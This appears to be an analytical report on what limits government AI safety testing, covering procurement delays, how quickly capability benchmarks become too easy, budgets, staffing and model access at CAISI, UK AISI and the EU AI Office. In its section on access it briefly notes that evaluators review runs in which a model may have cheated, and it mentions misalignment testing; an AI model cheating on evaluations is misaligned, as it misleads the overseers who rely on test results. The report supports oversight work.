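An agency can avoid contracting delays by buying ahead, but it then has to guess what it will need. NIST took 178 days to get from the solicitation to the first recorded order, and writing the questions would add eight weeks. To have the test ready on the first day of access, an agency working at that pace would have to issue its solicitation 234 days earlier. About nine flagship models would come out in that time, and the test might be too easy by the time it was ready.

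### How quickly tests go out of date

For software tasks, we can estimate how much too easy the tests will be. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 110 days. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that it completes half the time. Over *d* days, the horizon therefore grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110).

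Task lengths double about 1.6 times in 178 days, so they roughly triple. By the same formula, they double over 114 days, grow almost fourfold over the 213 days of NIST's cyber purchase, and grow nearly ninefold over 343 days.

A buyer could allow for this by asking for tasks harder than today's models can manage. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If an agency issued a solicitation now and placed its first order 178 days later, it would want tasks that take a specialist about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Measuring how long people need for such a task requires paying specialists to spend those two weeks on it, so the time needed to produce tasks tends to grow as models improve.

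METR has also had trouble keeping its own tests hard enough, without any government contracts involved. The tasks behind its first estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). It published a larger set in late January 2026, but models had nearly exhausted it by March, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66. On 8 May, METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. This was 99 days after it published the set, less time than NIST needed to sign its agreements.

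Tests of other skills can also quickly become too easy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* covers 37 benchmarks of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 had nearly perfect scores on four of them, and GPT-6 Astra, released 133 days later, had nearly perfect scores on ten.

The threefold figure is reasonably robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of that size would make the rise over 178 days between 2.8-fold and 3.5-fold. The choice of tasks matters somewhat more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would make the rise fourfold.

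A threefold rise in time horizons is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for models than a 2-minute one, but that outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Today's horizons are well above 30 minutes, so tripling them should be a substantial step.

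Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is much messier than a benchmark. At 80% success, task lengths extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work. This gap is a serious problem for using the trend to forecast which jobs AI can do. It matters less here because an automated cyber test is itself a benchmark, and the buyer wants to know when models will pass it.

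### Why the estimate does not fit biology

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the results, so developers can train models on tasks like these by rewarding correct answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

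Biology testers often want to know whether a model helps a person do laboratory work, which depends on the person's practical skill as well as the model's knowledge. An experiment may run for days before anyone knows whether it worked. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. Biology tests therefore probably become outdated too, but there is no good reason to assume that this happens every 3.6 months.

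DualChem suggests that a chemistry test can last longer. In the 20 months between the announcement of Scale's partnership and the publication of the questions, software horizons would have grown almost fiftyfold at METR's pace. Yet FedScoop reported that the models Scale tested generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. The test was still usable when it came out, but Scale may have made the questions harder as it went along, so this isn't proof that chemistry tests last longer.

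### Staff and budgets

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts UK AISI's budget at around $80 million. In the summer of 2025, DSIT signed two contracts for UK AISI worth £10 million in total, which is more than CAISSI's annual budget, though the contracts may run for more than a year.

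At an illustrative $250,000 a year per technical employee, including overheads, CAISSI's budget would pay for 40 people and nothing else. The AI Office had more than 140 staff by mid-2026. Over 40 of them worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to the parliamentary reply that Pisonero Hernández reported. The AI Office also has regulatory duties, so its headcount does not directly measure testing capacity.

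Current staff numbers for CAISI and UK AISI are harder to find. NIST's careers page describes CAISI's teams as small. Before it changed its name in 2025, UK AISI wrote that it had built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world.

CAISSI's budget may grow. NIST's budget slides from June 2026 list $17.0 million more for AI in fiscal 2027, and half of that would almost double CAISSI's budget if the centre received it. The same month, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

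### Faster contracts

If NIST could have signed any contract in a day, SecureBio might have started in November 2024 instead of October 2025. Its tests might then have been ready for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Slow contracting probably did delay the centre's work on new tests that need outside specialists.

Faster contracts would have made no difference to the tests CAISI already had, and it seems to have done a lot with those. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by 5 May 2026. The public record contains two orders for tests, which took effect in September and October 2025 and were worth at most $2.4 million together. CAISI did its earlier evaluations without these orders and its later ones with a fairly small amount of bought-in work.

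The count is limited evidence because NIST did not break it down by date or describe how thorough each evaluation was. A centre could complete 40 quick evaluations on its own and still need contractors for slow ones, such as uplift studies. None of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's published work on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered help with chemical or biological weapons. This gap is the weakest part of that work and is consistent with a need for contractors.

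Outside help can take a long time even when it isn't a purchase. The Scale agreement needed no competition, but the questions still took 20 months to appear. NIST's chemical and biological purchase took at least 343 days to reach its first order. SecureBio could have spent another eight months after that order writing tests and still finished in less than Scale's 20 months.

This comparison is rough. A partner in joint research may feel less pressure to deliver than a paid contractor, and CAISSI may have used the questions before Scale published them. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. If so, a second set should take less time. But it's hard to conclude from those 20 months that procurement rules are the main reason new tests are slow.

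Somebody has to invent a new test when a model turns out to have a dangerous ability that nobody had prepared for, which is when faster contracts would seem most useful. Apollo Research needed no government contract to examine Claude Opus 4.6, and it still couldn't develop the experiments it wanted before the release. A one-day contract would have helped a government tester in the same position hire experts or recruit participants, but it would have done little to speed up the design of the experiments.

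### Longer access

Lack of access is sometimes clearly what holds testing back, as it was for the AI Office with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Neither more money nor procurement reform would have changed that.

Once testers have a model, the value of extra days depends on the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps in one of its evaluations. Staff connect the model and learn how it behaves, then use a small set of tasks to find the software setup that gets the best performance from it. They run every task in a larger set six times, which makes about 1,000 runs. In theory the runs take a day, but equipment breaks and tasks need repair. People then review runs in which the model may have cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

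A 7-day window is therefore too short for most evaluations of this kind, but the 28 days METR had with GPT-5 are enough. Extending the window from 7 days to 28 could allow the same staff to finish an evaluation they would otherwise leave incomplete. Extending it from 28 days to 49 would mainly help with studies that involve people or tests that have not yet been designed.

METR's publication dates also suggest that early access helps. METR published its time horizons for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max around their release, after weeks of access to each model. For the next seven flagships in the table of releases, from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.4, it published 15 to 77 days after release, with a median of 36.

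The second group is also the best evidence that access is not the only problem. Anyone could use those seven models from the day they came out, yet the median delay before METR's results appeared was longer than the average gap between flagships. If access were the only obstacle, the results should have appeared within a week or two. METR says its limited capacity may delay measurements or lead it to skip a model.

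Access also involves more than the number of days testers get. They may learn less about a model's abilities in a month with a version that refuses dangerous questions than in a week with one that answers them. The AI Security Institute asked for a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off and train the model further. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's staff.

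Charnock and colleagues suggest giving testers deeper access the more a model has changed. For a minor update, testers might only send the model questions and read its answers. They would get limited access to its internal workings after a large jump in ability, and full access after a step change. This would reserve the longest and most expensive tests for the models that most need them. But deeper access also takes up the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may have few people who know how to set it up securely, and that those people may be busy. Developers may therefore be short of the same kind of staff as testers are.

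The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" versions of a model, which would give testers more days without delaying a release. How close a proxy has to be to the final model is still an open scientific question.

### More staff

A rough calculation shows why capacity runs out. Between them, the three largest developers release a flagship every 26 days on average, and from February to June 2026 a major open-weight model came out every 16 days. Combined, that is about one new model every ten days. If one team tests one model at a time and needs one to two weeks for each, the work will take between 70% and 140% of its available time. Even at 70%, a cluster of releases like the one in November 2025 would create a backlog. The estimate doesn't include time for writing new tests.

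Extra staff would help most with work done before a model arrives. They could prepare tests for more kinds of danger and then run them in the same week. But they couldn't shorten a three-day laboratory task to one day or get a developer to hand over the model sooner.

AI cannot yet do much of the work of designing tests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. People who are good at designing tests are therefore likely to stay scarce for a while, even as models take over more of the programming.

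CAISI has particular difficulty with staffing. Its employees must be US citizens and work in person. According to ABC News, employees have left, and in April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also been the centre's acting director. Officials cannot easily commit to a three-year testing plan when they don't know who will lead the centre.

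Some of the problems are unrelated to staff numbers. According to Reuters, a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason to move CAISI's leadership closer to the White House. The centre has also stopped publishing its results. This pause reduces the tests' benefit to everyone outside government, but it is not a binding constraint on testing in the sense used here, because resuming publication would not make any test earlier or more thorough.

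### More money or computing

Comparing the American and British bodies is a partial check on what a larger budget can achieve. UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and has bought outside help from many more suppliers. Even so, its misalignment testing of Claude Opus 4.6 lasted three working days, no longer than CAISI's week. A larger budget evidently doesn't lead a developer to share a model earlier.

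UK AISI's larger budget probably lets it cover more dangers within the same few days, and pay for the participants and laboratory work that uplift studies require. CAISSI could hardly afford these on the same scale, since DSIT's £5 million contract with Prolific for study participants would alone use up more than half of CAISSI's annual budget.

Computing appears to be a smaller obstacle. METR's 1,000 runs should take about a day when nothing breaks, and developers have given METR free use of their models. Making 100 long attempts at a simulated attack with an open-weight model would cost less than $5,000, even at the higher of UK AISI's two estimates.

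Open-weight models are a partial exception, because someone has to host them. METR needs a provider that runs the model correctly and keeps none of the test data, and NIST wanted much the same when it searched for a hosting company. More computing power might have let CAISI run its full cyber test on DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of a sample, but would not have helped with the missing biology tests.

### Whether slow contracts cause the staff shortage

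There is a good argument that contracts and staff are one problem. A small centre does not need to employ every virologist and hacker it may want, because it can hire them by the hour through a company. If the contract takes most of a year to sign, the centre's own employees have to do the work in the meantime, and they look overstretched. On this view, slow contracting causes the apparent staff shortage, so it is wrong to treat staff as the limit and contracts as harmless.

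NIST's purchases fit the argument fairly well. In late 2024 NIST was looking for outsiders to do much of the chemistry and biology work that a testing body does, but it had no recorded order for any of that work until October 2025. CAISI's own staff could not have replaced a laboratory and its participants by working harder.

But contractors also take up the centre's staff time. The same few experts who run the tests have to describe the work, judge the bids, explain the danger to the supplier and check that the finished test measures what it should. DSIT hired Capgemini to help UK AISI work with outside developers of evaluations, which suggests that signing contracts was not the institute's only difficulty.

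Agencies can also bring people in without a contract. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions federal hiring and guest researchers. CAISI gets help from specialists in other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group it convenes on AI and national security. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would extend NIST's power to hire critical technical experts through 2035 and set rules for temporary fellows from outside government. These routes suit individuals and are a poor substitute for a company that can supply a laboratory and 200 participants.

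Testing bodies that buy faster are also stretched, which is evidence against slow contracting as the main cause of the shortage. UK AISI's call-offs took as little as 22 days from invitation to start, but the institute still had to limit its misalignment work on Opus 4.6 to a narrow set of scenarios. METR has no government procurement rules to follow, and it also runs short of capacity. Slow contracting is probably still the main cause for laboratory studies and specialist biology, where a testing body can't realistically hire everyone it needs. The case is much weaker for software and cyber tests, where METR's experience suggests that a body free to hire and buy as it likes would still struggle to keep up.
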